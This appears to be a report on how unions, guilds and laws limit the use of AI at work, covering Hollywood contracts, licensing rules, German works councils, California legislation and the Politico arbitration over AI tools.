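The writers', actors' and directors' contracts expire close together. In 2023 the writers' contract ran out on May 1 and the other two on June 30, so if the studios let one dispute drag on, they risked a second. Famous actors also would not promote their films while on strike, which hurt releases the studios had already paid for.

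The strikes took a while to hurt the studios, which had finished programs to release and saved the money they would have spent making new ones. In July 2023 Netflix raised its forecast of that year's free cash flow from $3.5 billion to at least $5 billion, partly because of the strikes. By September, Warner Bros. Discovery expected the strikes to reduce its annual earnings by $300 million to $500 million.

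### What the guilds won in 2023

The WGA proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The AMPTP rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The writers walked out on May 2 and stayed out for 148 days.

Under the contract writers won, AI is not a "writer" and the text it produces is not "literary material", as the law firm DLA Piper (2023) explained. A screenwriter's pay and credit depend on what has already been written, so without these definitions a studio could have generated a poor first draft, paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite, and given the writer only part of the credit. Now the studio must treat that person as the first writer, according to the WGA's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence*. The studio may still generate the draft, but doing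 so no longer reduces the writer's fee.

The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them contains AI-generated text. It cannot require them to use AI software, though they may choose to if the studio agrees, according to the WGA's summary (2023).

The law firm McGuireWoods noted that the guild had also demanded that studios not train AI on its members' work. The guild did not win this demand. Instead, each side reserved its legal rights, and the companies agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year if asked, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*.

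The minimum staffing clause may protect more writing jobs than any other, though it doesn't mention AI. A series of 7 to 12 episodes must now employ at least five writers, and one of 13 or more must employ at least six. A studio has to hire that many even if it thinks two writers with a chatbot could do the work. The clause doesn't apply when one writer writes every episode, and AI could make such series more common.

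The actors struck from July 14 to November 9. The two strikes shut down the industry for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. The actors won the right to consent to digital replicas and be paid for them, and SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) sets out the terms. A studio that wants to put an actor's replica in a different film must describe the intended use, get consent, and pay at least the daily minimum for a performer. The studio doesn't need consent for changes that leave a scene "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded".

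Extras got a stronger rule. A studio may not use replicas to meet the number of extras it must hire on union terms for a scene, but it can use them beyond that number, for example to fill the rest of a stadium.

When members asked whether a producer could decline to hire them for refusing a digital replica, SAG-AFTRA answered, "The short answer is yes." A star can insist on other terms, but an extra who refuses will probably lose the day's work.

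For synthetic performers, the union won only notice and a chance to bargain over payment, "if any".

The directors had settled in June, about a month into the writers' strike. Screen Daily reported that their contract confirmed that generative AI could not replace members' work. On paper this is one of the strongest terms any of the guilds won, and the directors got it without striking. But the writers' strike may have won them part of their deal, because the studios already had one guild on strike and the actors' deadline approaching, and so had good reason to settle with the directors quickly.

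### What changed in 2026

The studios wanted longer contracts in 2026 to put off the next possible strike. They pushed the writers to accept a five-year contract instead of the usual three, and all three guilds settled for four years. A walkout "never seemed to be in the cards" during the actors' talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

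The writers kept their 2023 rules and gained a right to written notice when a studio licenses their work for AI training. Under the contract text in WGA (2026), a studio must give this notice only if it licenses the work for money, to an unaffiliated company, to train a commercial system that is open to the public. The guild can then ask to meet about the license, including any payment to writers. A studio that trains its own private system on its old scripts does not have to give notice, although the guild can ask about such plans at the twice-yearly meetings.

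The actors made their largest gain on synthetic performers. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", caused an uproar in 2025, and many expected the union to demand a "Tilly tax", a payment to a union fund of what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* called this a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

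The studios agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds this value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). So a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person has to explain why a replica of a paid actor would not do. The producer must also notify the union and bargain with it on a fixed schedule. If the union thinks a producer has broken these terms, it can seek damages in arbitration.

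Other changes closed gaps in the replica rules. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without a scan, and the contract treats it like any other replica. From July 2027, producers of new films will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub the performance into another language. A producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan a performer, but this requirement is weak because the producer does not automatically have to disclose the reason.

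A new clause bars studios from using replicas to replace strikers. If actors walked out when a studio had filmed all but two of a lead actor's scenes, generating the missing scenes could let it release the film on time, and the strike would cost it much less. The clause forbids this where the use would require the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. It does not cover synthetic performers or small changes that need no consent. It also may not help much when another union strikes, because actors whose own contract is in force may have no right to stop work.

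The directors gained authority over AI-generated footage. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) states that "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Studios must tell directors during hiring talks whether they plan to use AI. They must also pay for a program to train DGA members in AI, which *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reported should start by the end of 2026. These terms protect the director's position better than the jobs of other DGA members. For example, a computer-generated battle scene still needs a director but may not need assistant directors to organize extras.

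| Guild and year | Term | Place on the six-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | AI text does not count as a writer's work or as source material | 5, reserved work, though only for pay and credit |
| Writers, 2023 | Minimum number of writers on a series | 5, minimum staffing |
| Writers, 2023 | No requirement to use AI software | 3, consent |
| Writers, 2023 | Disclosure of AI-generated material | 1, notice |
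| Writers, 2023 | Meetings on AI twice a year | 2, consultation |
| Directors, 2023 | A person must do members' work | 5, reserved work |
| Actors, 2023 | Consent and pay for replicas | 3, consent and payment |
| Actors, 2023 | No replicas in place of required extras | 5, minimum staffing |
| Actors, 2023 | Notice and bargaining over synthetic performers | 2, duty to bargain |
| All three, 2026 | Notice of paid licenses for AI training | 1, notice, with a meeting on request |
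| Actors, 2026 | "Significant additional value" test | Between 2 and 5 |
| Actors, 2026 | Business reason for a scan | 3, an extra condition on seeking consent |
| Actors, 2026 | No replicas of strikers | 6, a ban, but only during a strike |
| Directors, 2026 | Authority over AI-generated footage | 5, reserved work |
| Directors, 2026 | Employer-funded AI training | Not a limit on AI |

None of the guilds won a job guarantee or severance pay for work lost to AI. Most of their members move from one project to the next, so they have no permanent job to guarantee.

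### Why the writers gained so little in 2026

The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI and described an industry still worn down by the 2023 strikes. It also pointed out that the writers had given the studios an extra year without the threat of a strike. (The guild's western branch was facing a strike by its own staff at the time.)

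The guild's president, Michele Mulroney, defended the deal as a way to rescue the health fund and build on the gains of 2023 "in the face of industry contraction", according to Screen Daily (2026). The fund was close to insolvency. Its costs had risen 13 percent a year since 2019, while fewer writers had work that brought in contributions. The deal should add at least $321 million to the fund over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies, according to the members' summary from WGA (2026). The new money is about $25,000 for each of the guild's roughly 11,000 members.

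The writers seem to have won this partly by accepting smaller raises. Most of their minimum rates rose 1.5 percent in the first year, while the actors' rose 3 percent. The guild may also have accepted weaker terms on AI, since urgently needing $280 million would have left it with less bargaining power for other demands.

The shrinking industry probably weakened all three guilds. Production jobs had fallen by 40 percent in four years, according to *DGA Responds to Slump by Limiting TV Actors From Taking Director Jobs* (2026). Members who have been out of work cannot afford a long strike, and a studio that is making fewer shows loses less when production stops. But the actors faced the same slump as the writers and gained more on AI, so the slump does not explain the difference.

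Low turnout is a poor explanation for the writers' 2026 deal, because they voted after the guild had reached it. Only 4,738 writers voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023, but people are more likely to vote on a contract after five months on strike. The 2026 turnout was still about 43 percent. That was higher than the directors' 41 percent in 2023, a record for their guild according to DGA (2023), and the actors' 19 percent in 2026.

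The earlier rules explain more, because they left the actors more room to improve their protections. The writers already had reserved work and minimum staffing, which are near the top of the scale, while the actors had only notice and bargaining over synthetic performers.

The writers had won nothing on AI training in 2023, and in December 2024 their guild wrote to the heads of seven studios demanding that they act against AI companies that used writers' work without permission. All three guilds ended up with much the same right to notice, even though the directors' health plan was in better shape than the writers' and the actors got more on other AI issues. This is probably because the studios had decided together not to share licensing revenue. According to TheWrap's report on the directors' deal, the AMPTP argued that the studios had not yet worked out how to make money from licensing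 work for AI training. A partnership between Disney and OpenAI had collapsed earlier in the year when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora.

If the studios find a way to make money from licensing, the guilds will learn of it through the notice. They cannot strike over payment until 2030, so until then they will have to persuade the studios to pay.

### The argument over synthetic performers

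Some SAG-AFTRA members also thought their contract was too weak. According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, they warned that it would do little to limit studios' use of AI performers, and that a four-year term was too long given how fast AI is changing. Nobody has defined "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means.

The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued that uncertainty itself deters producers. He expected bargaining and arbitration over a synthetic performer to take about a month. A producer would have to fit that month into the shooting schedule and could still lose the arbitration.

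How well the test deters producers depends heavily on the size of the damages. Suppose a role would pay an actor $50,000 and a synthetic performer would cost $10,000, so the producer could save $40,000. A Tilly tax of $50,000 would always wipe out that saving. Under the test, a producer who expects to lose half of such cases will be deterred only if the damages are likely to exceed $80,000 (ignoring the cost of delay). If an arbitrator could award no more than the actor's pay, the expected penalty would be at most $25,000 and the producer would go ahead. The contract therefore improves on a simple claim for lost wages by allowing damages that are "not necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned, though it does not guarantee that an arbitrator will award more.

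The test could restrain rich studios better than the tax, because a studio could pay the tax and keep using synthetic performers, while the test requires it to justify each one. But the tax would have raised money for actors without a dispute over every role.

SAG-AFTRA said in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that it accepted the fourth year only after the employers made it worthwhile. A longer contract can also help a union whose members are becoming easier to replace, because the limits it has already won stay in force for longer. But AI may create problems the contract does not cover, and by 2030 a strike may cost the studios less. Martin Cid Magazine reported that the DGA's president, Christopher Nolan, accepted a four-year contract so that the three contracts would keep expiring together. The writers' contract will end on May 1, 2030,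 and the other two on June 30.

### Video games, animation and commercials

SAG-AFTRA also represents video game performers, who struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. Studios record the movements of some of these performers to animate characters, and one issue was whether the AI terms would protect them even when nobody could recognize them in the finished game.

Video game performers were in a weaker position than film actors. Games take years to make, performers are a small part of the work, and companies can hire people outside the union. The strike also exempted many games already in production. But like the musicians who stopped recording in 1942, the performers could still earn a living from other work, in film, television and commercials and at game companies that signed interim agreements.

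The game performers' contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, which puts it on the third step. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Smizer and Thomas (2026) presented these terms as new standards for AI and digital replicas in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Film and television actors got their own strike clause a year later without striking. Disney and Warner Bros. were involved in both sets of talks, so the game performers' strike may have helped the film and television actors win their clause.

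The Animation Guild, whose members include artists, writers and technicians at Los Angeles studios, settled in November 2024 without a strike. Its contract provides for notice and consultation when studios want artists to use generative AI, but still lets the studios require them to use it. That puts the contract on the bottom two steps. Some members of the guild's negotiating committee opposed the deal because they thought the AI terms were too weak. About 76 percent of voters approved it, compared with 95 percent for the video game contract.

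Performers have also won AI terms without a strike, so the difference between these two contracts does not show that striking is decisive. Advertisers agreed to rules on replicas in 2025 (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that television animation voice actors won expanded AI protections. They ratified their contracts in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

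Workers' bargaining power probably depends as much on what they supply as on whether they strike. A digital replica copies an identifiable actor, so the studio knows whose consent to seek, and some states require this consent by law. An animator's drawings generally belong to the studio, which can also send much of the work to cheaper studios abroad. The Animation Guild might have won more by striking, but the industry had already laid off many of its members.

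## Licences, property rights and laws

Actors can refuse a digital replica partly because many states give people rights in their own face and voice. Therapists have a licence, German employees can elect a works council, and the Teamsters can lobby a governor. Workers can use these sources of power without striking, so they matter most to those who cannot strike or whose strikes would barely affect their employers.

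### Work that only a licensed person may do

A licence reserves certain acts for people who meet the state's requirements, and more than a fifth of US workers hold one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* applied this idea to AI in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counselors, to provide therapy. They can use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep records, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions, or write treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

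The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers worked with officials and legislators on the state's law prohibiting AI therapy, and both chambers passed it unanimously, according to the licensing department's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). The department said the law would protect therapists' jobs as well as patients.

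This is reserved work, the fifth step on the six-step scale, but it does not guarantee how many jobs there will be. Suppose each therapist at a clinic spends 30 hours a week with clients and 10 on notes and bills. If AI cuts the paperwork to 2 hours, four therapists can see all the clients who used to need five therapists.

The law can still improve therapists' pay. Suppose a counseling company and its therapists would have $10 million a year to divide if they reached an agreement. Without one, the therapists could earn $4 million elsewhere, and the company could make $5 million by using a chatbot instead. If they split the surplus equally, the therapists get $4.5 million. If the law rules out the chatbot and the company could make only $1 million without its therapists, the therapists get $6.5 million. But the company may be able to hire other licensed therapists. If it could make $4 million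 that way, its current therapists get only $5 million. A licence that protects workers from being replaced by machines therefore helps them less when their employer can easily find other licensed people.

California has a similar rule for health insurance. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, which the California Medical Association sponsored, took effect in January 2025. An insurer may use AI to help review a request for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified clinician may refuse, delay or change the treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The Act does not explicitly ban software from approving treatment, so insurers may still be able to automate approvals, which would leave reviewers with much less to do.

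Aviation rules require a minimum number of crew rather than reserving particular tasks for licensed workers. The Federal Aviation Administration requires at least two pilots on major airlines' flights, however capable the autopilot, so pilots do not have to bargain for the second pilot's job. This helps them a lot because the Railway Labor Act can delay a strike for months or years. But regulators can change crew rules. Many airliners carried a flight engineer until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely, and the job disappeared as airlines retired older planes. The second pilot's job looks more secure for now. In 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator concluded that, with today's cockpits, it could not show that one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as two.

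California's nurses won a broader rule in September 2026. Their union sponsored a bill, AB 1979, that bars clinics and hospitals from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed person, according to CalMatters. The nurses had first asked for a ban on replacing licensed staff's judgment with AI. Doctors, hospitals and insurers opposed the bill, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. After legislators softened it, hospitals became neutral, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The doctors' association had sponsored its own bill, but that bill restricted insurers, while the nurses' bill also covered doctors' offices, where doctors are often the employers.

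### Utah's prescribing pilot

The nurses' rule covers only functions that the law reserves for licensed people, and a state can choose to reserve fewer of them. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which relax a rule for a company that wants to test a product. In January 2026 it signed one with the start-up Doctronic. Patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes can now renew a prescription by chatting with an AI if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* explains.

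The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board argued that renewals were "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", but the state kept the program running, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In May, Medical Economics (2026) reported early results suggesting that the program was working. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, asked the board to press for physician oversight.

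Doctors have one of the most valuable licences in the country, but Utah did not consult them about its pilot of AI prescription renewals. Renewals are a small part of their work, and some doctors may be glad to lose them, so the pilot has probably cost them little income and matters more as a precedent. A licence can give workers a lot of bargaining power against an employer, but none against a government that decides to change the rules.

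### Faces, voices and scripts

Many US states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. A 2024 California law, which SAG-AFTRA supported, makes it harder for performers to sign this right away by accident. A contract clause that lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union.

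A likeness right is worth as much as the person's identity is worth to the buyer. A film studio that wants a particular star has to pay that star. A call center worker could object if her employer cloned her voice, but the employer could use a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody. For the same reason, likeness rights give actors little protection against synthetic performers, and SAG-AFTRA had to bargain for that protection separately.

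Screenwriters benefit from a different rule. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office considers writing a prompt alone insufficient for authorship, though it will protect what a person adds to AI-generated text. A studio that filmed a purely AI-generated script might therefore be unable to stop a rival from copying the dialogue.

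This gives studios their own reason to employ writers. When the Writers Guild won its AI terms in 2023, the entertainment lawyer Susan Abramovitch suggested that the studios might have agreed to human revision of AI drafts partly to keep their copyright. She also warned about scripts from models trained on copyrighted works. Producers guarantee to distributors that a script infringes nobody's rights, and their insurance depends on that guarantee being true. But one writer who substantially revises an AI draft may give a studio most of the copyright it wants. The rule gives studios no reason to hire the five or six writers that the guild's contract requires on many series.

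Most employees own nothing comparable. Under US copyright law, the employer counts as the author of whatever employees create as part of their jobs. An insurer therefore owns its claims adjusters' reports and generally does not need their permission to train a system on them. Copyright protects the text of a report but not the way an adjuster works, so adjusters cannot forbid software that does the job as they did. Screenwriters usually sign away their copyright, so their leverage comes from their union and from what a studio still needs them to write.

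### What a German works council can do

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The employer must inform and consult the council, and for some decisions needs its consent. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, though most large ones do. A council may not call a strike. Its powers come from the Works Constitution Act, which parliament amended in 2021 to mention AI.

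| Employer's plan | What the council can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce any AI system that changes how people work | Demand information and consultation during planning, and have an expert examine the system | Stop the employer after proper consultation |
| Introduce software that can monitor employees | Block it until both sides agree or a conciliation committee rules | Keep it out if the committee allows it |
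| Use AI to set criteria for hiring, transfers or dismissals | Withhold consent to the criteria until the committee rules | Choose the people |
| Reorganize the business around AI, in a company with more than 20 employees | Demand talks and, in most cases, force a severance plan | Prevent the job cuts |

German works councils can block monitoring software, which the courts take to include any system that can record what individual employees do, even if the employer has no plan to watch them. Most workplace software keeps such records. If the council and the employer cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council can therefore delay a system and win conditions on its use, much as US dockworkers can through arbitration, but it cannot veto the system permanently.

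Few of the employees elected to a council can judge a vendor's technical documents. Before 2021, a council that wanted an outside expert had to show that it needed one. The law now presumes this need when a council is assessing an AI system, and the employer pays. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee, so a reluctant employer can dispute either.

Works councils' strongest right depends on monitoring, so it may not cover the uses of AI that threaten jobs most. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The company could not see what they typed, so it could not use the tool to monitor them. A system that replaces a whole translation department may also record little about employees, because few of them are left. The council could probably get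 the translators severance pay but could not keep them in their jobs.

### The Teamsters and driverless trucks

A start-up that runs driverless trucks has no drivers who could strike. The Teamsters, a union that represents many US truck drivers, have therefore tried to limit the technology by law. In 2023 they sponsored a California bill that would have required a human driver on board self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that existing regulation was sufficient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He rejected a nearly identical bill a year later in the California Office of the Governor's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024).

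Driverless trucks stayed off the road after the vetoes because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still barred heavy autonomous vehicles. It lifted that ban in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. Twenty trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year could cover that distance in six months.

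On August 5, Teamsters California (2026) sued the DMV, alleging that it had circumvented state law. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that the DMV issued the first testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, while the case was pending. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the dispute will pass to his successor.

Both sides have made large claims about jobs, and neither is a neutral forecaster. A California labor leader said in 2023 that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023), and the Teamsters now put the figure at about 400,000 (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). The president of the American Trucking Associations told Congress that autonomous trucks would not displace drivers at all (Transport Topics, *Newsom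 Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*).

### No Robo Bosses and the other 2026 laws

California's unions did better with a bill on the use of software to manage workers. The first No Robo Bosses Act would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed a new version, SB 947, on September 30, 2026.

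From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss an employee must have a person check the decision against other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate the decision, the employer may not act on the software's output. The employer must also notify the employee, who can ask for a description of the data behind the decision, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains.

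The bill became narrower before it reached the governor. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it once covered "deactivation", or dismissing a gig worker from an app, and gave workers a copy of their data from the past 12 months. An early draft also let workers sue for damages. The final law covers only employees, entitles them to a description of the data instead of a copy, and leaves enforcement to public officials, with a $500 penalty per violation. It also lets a union waive the law in a contract that meets certain conditions, which gives union members something to trade in negotiations.

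Newsom signed several other union-backed AI bills that month, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

| Law | Sponsor | Main requirement | Place on the six-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 928 | California Faculty Association | California State University may not replace faculty with AI | 5, reserved work |
| AB 2148 | California Federation of Teachers | Public school employees and contractors must be people | 5, reserved work |
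| AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | Licensed clinicians make clinical decisions | 5, reserved work |
| AB 1609 | Communications Workers of America | Customers can reach a human representative within 15 minutes | 5, reserved work |
| SB 947 | Labor federation and Teamsters | A person reviews AI-based discipline and dismissals | 5, in a mild form |
| AB 1883 | Labor federation and Teamsters | No AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions | 6, a ban on one use |
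| SB 951 | Labor federation | More information for workers about layoffs that AI causes | 1, notice |

Legislation can help workers who have little bargaining power of their own. Call center workers are easy to replace and rarely have a union, but under the customer service law, every company that serves Californians may now need a few of them. Those workers could presumably be overseas, in Manila for example.

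### Why some bills pass

Unions have more leverage over politicians than over many employers. California's labor leaders told Governor Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two on health care, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). A governor with no further ambitions might have signed fewer. But the No Robo Bosses bill was narrower than the version he had first vetoed, so politics may explain only part of why he changed his mind.

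Unions usually argue from public safety because protecting members' jobs is rarely enough to win over other voters. The Teamsters presented their lawsuit as protection against dangerous trucks, and the president of the nurses' union called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" in a National Nurses United statement. But if driverless trucks turn out to crash less than human drivers, safety will become a reason to remove the driver.

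The strength of the opposition also matters. Companies working on autonomous vehicles spent at least $250,000 on lobbying before the 2023 veto and bought dinner for two of Newsom's senior aides, according to 404 Media's *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*. That is a small sum for a decision of this size, about a dollar for each job labor leaders said was at stake. The industry's argument that California would fall further behind other states may have mattered more. In Illinois, by contrast, no legislator voted against the therapy law.

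The cost to employers probably explains many of these results. The Teamsters backed both the truck bills and the No Robo Bosses Act, and the same governor decided on all of them. Requiring a driver would remove much of the saving from a driverless truck, while a human check on dismissals takes an employer a few hours. As in a strike, a limit that costs employers less is easier to win because they will spend less to defeat it. The laws for schools and universities also fit this pattern, since they bind public employers and most private companies have no reason to fight them.

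Unions have got much less from Congress. Axios lists four bills that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US union federation, supports:

- The No Robot Bosses Act would restrict automated employment decisions.
- The Stop Spying Bosses Act would restrict workplace surveillance.
- The NO FAKES Act would create a national right in one's voice and likeness.
- The AI Civil Rights Act would target discrimination by algorithms.

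The Economic Policy Institute also wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which does not mention AI but could strengthen workers' bargaining power more than the other four bills. It would stop employers from permanently replacing strikers and would legalize secondary boycotts. None of the five bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will have to be reintroduced. Lauren McFerran, who leads the Tech Institute, blames the slow progress on the industry's lobbying budgets.

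### Protection for workers at users' expense

Rules that reserve work for people can make services slower and more expensive. Without Doctronic, a patient in Utah may wait days or weeks for an appointment to renew a routine prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Illinois law denies AI therapy to people who cannot afford a human therapist. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the truck lawsuit obstructionist. On this view, people who already have the jobs are using safety as an excuse to keep competitors out. Illinois officials gave this view some support by listing therapists' jobs among the law's benefits.

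Defenders of these rules can point out that consumer groups support some of them. Public Citizen backed the Utah board's call to suspend the prescribing pilot, and Consumer Watchdog supported the California nurses. There is also some evidence of harm. Illinois officials cited a news report that a therapy chatbot had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. But one bad answer in a test doesn't show how often such chatbots hurt people, or whether they are worse than having no therapist, which is the realistic alternative for many.

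Whether users gain depends mostly on whose interests the AI serves. An insurer's software can save the insurer money by refusing treatment, so patients and doctors both benefit if a doctor has to make that decision. A prescription refill service saves the patient time, so a rule that protects the doctor's role is more likely to leave the patient worse off.

The objection is weaker against a rule that permits the technology once it has been shown to work well. California, for example, will allow driverless trucks that complete the required mileage and pass a safety review. The Illinois law has neither an expiry date nor an exception for systems that perform well. Even if an AI therapist outperformed human ones in clinical trials, it would remain illegal there until the legislature changed the law. The social workers' association would have good reason to oppose that change.

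## How limits on AI are enforced

A state agency in Illinois can fine a company that offers AI therapy, but a union has to enforce the AI clauses in its own contract. It must find out what the employer is doing and show that a clause covers it. Then it files a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. If the two sides can't settle the grievance, an arbitrator decides the case. A union that wins still needs a remedy that undoes the damage or discourages the employer from breaking the clause again.

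The NewsGuild has quickly gained AI clauses to enforce. It counted more than two dozen contracts with AI language in *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, and its parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), later counted 58 in *It's in Your Contract*. Axios reported that there were 85 to 90 by July 2026. These totals include contracts that ban AI layoffs and contracts that only create committees to discuss AI, so they are a poor guide to how many would limit what an employer can do.

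### The Politico case

In 2024 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also follow Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

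The dispute concerned two tools. During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, Politico put AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage without an editor's review. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars. The union also alleged that Politico quietly removed errors instead of following its usual correction procedure. In March 2025 Politico launched Report-Builder, which wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. It produced claims that *Roe v. Wade* was still the law, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025).

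The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the hearing took place in July 2025. Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified that he would not publish Report-Builder's faulty output as articles. But he argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and no journalist reviewed its reports (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*). If that argument held, a publisher could avoid its editorial standards by keeping editors away from the tool.

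The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025, finding that Politico had broken the notice, bargaining and oversight terms with both tools. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes the decision as calling some of Report-Builder's output "erroneous and even absurd". Management told staff it respected the ruling and called for the company to "adapt quickly", according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025). After months of talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Most of these details come from the union, but management accepted the ruling.

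The union would probably have won less with the notice clause alone, because Politico might have been able to launch both tools after waiting 60 days and bargaining in good faith. The oversight clause was harder to satisfy, since an editor would have had to check every report, which would have removed much of the reason to automate them. The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". A more accurate tool would weaken the union's argument about quality, but Politico would still have to give notice and provide oversight.

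### Finding out

Politico's journalists could see the summaries on their own homepage. When an insurer uses AI to rank claims, a union has much less to notice. Even journalists can be caught off guard. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that staff at the *Tacoma News Tribune*, owned by the newspaper chain McClatchy, noticed a subtly rewritten version of a story on the paper's website, which was an AI test that nobody had told them about.

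Asking management about its use of AI may not produce a reliable answer. When the publisher Ziff Davis negotiated with staff at *PCMag*, *Mashable* and *Lifehacker* in 2024, it said it had no plans for new AI tools. A news report then revealed that AdVon, a company behind AI articles with fake bylines at other publications, had once listed Ziff Davis as a client, according to CWA's *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The listing made the company's assurances hard to rely on, though it did not prove that Ziff Davis had published such articles. Union members may also miss a breach because many don't know what their contract says.

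Some unions have therefore negotiated a right to information about their employers' technology. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), the UC Berkeley Labor Center's inventory, collects technology provisions from more than 175 agreements, found in a review of over 500 contracts. One air traffic controllers' union contract gives the union's representative the same access to data as the employer's during a technology transition, and written updates whenever the system changes, according to excerpts in *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education* (Kresge, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Updates are especially useful with AI, because a vendor can add article-writing to a transcription tool that the union has already accepted. The inventory cannot show how common such rights are, and Equitable Growth (2026) notes that nobody has comprehensive data on how many union members these contracts cover.

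### Whether the clause applies

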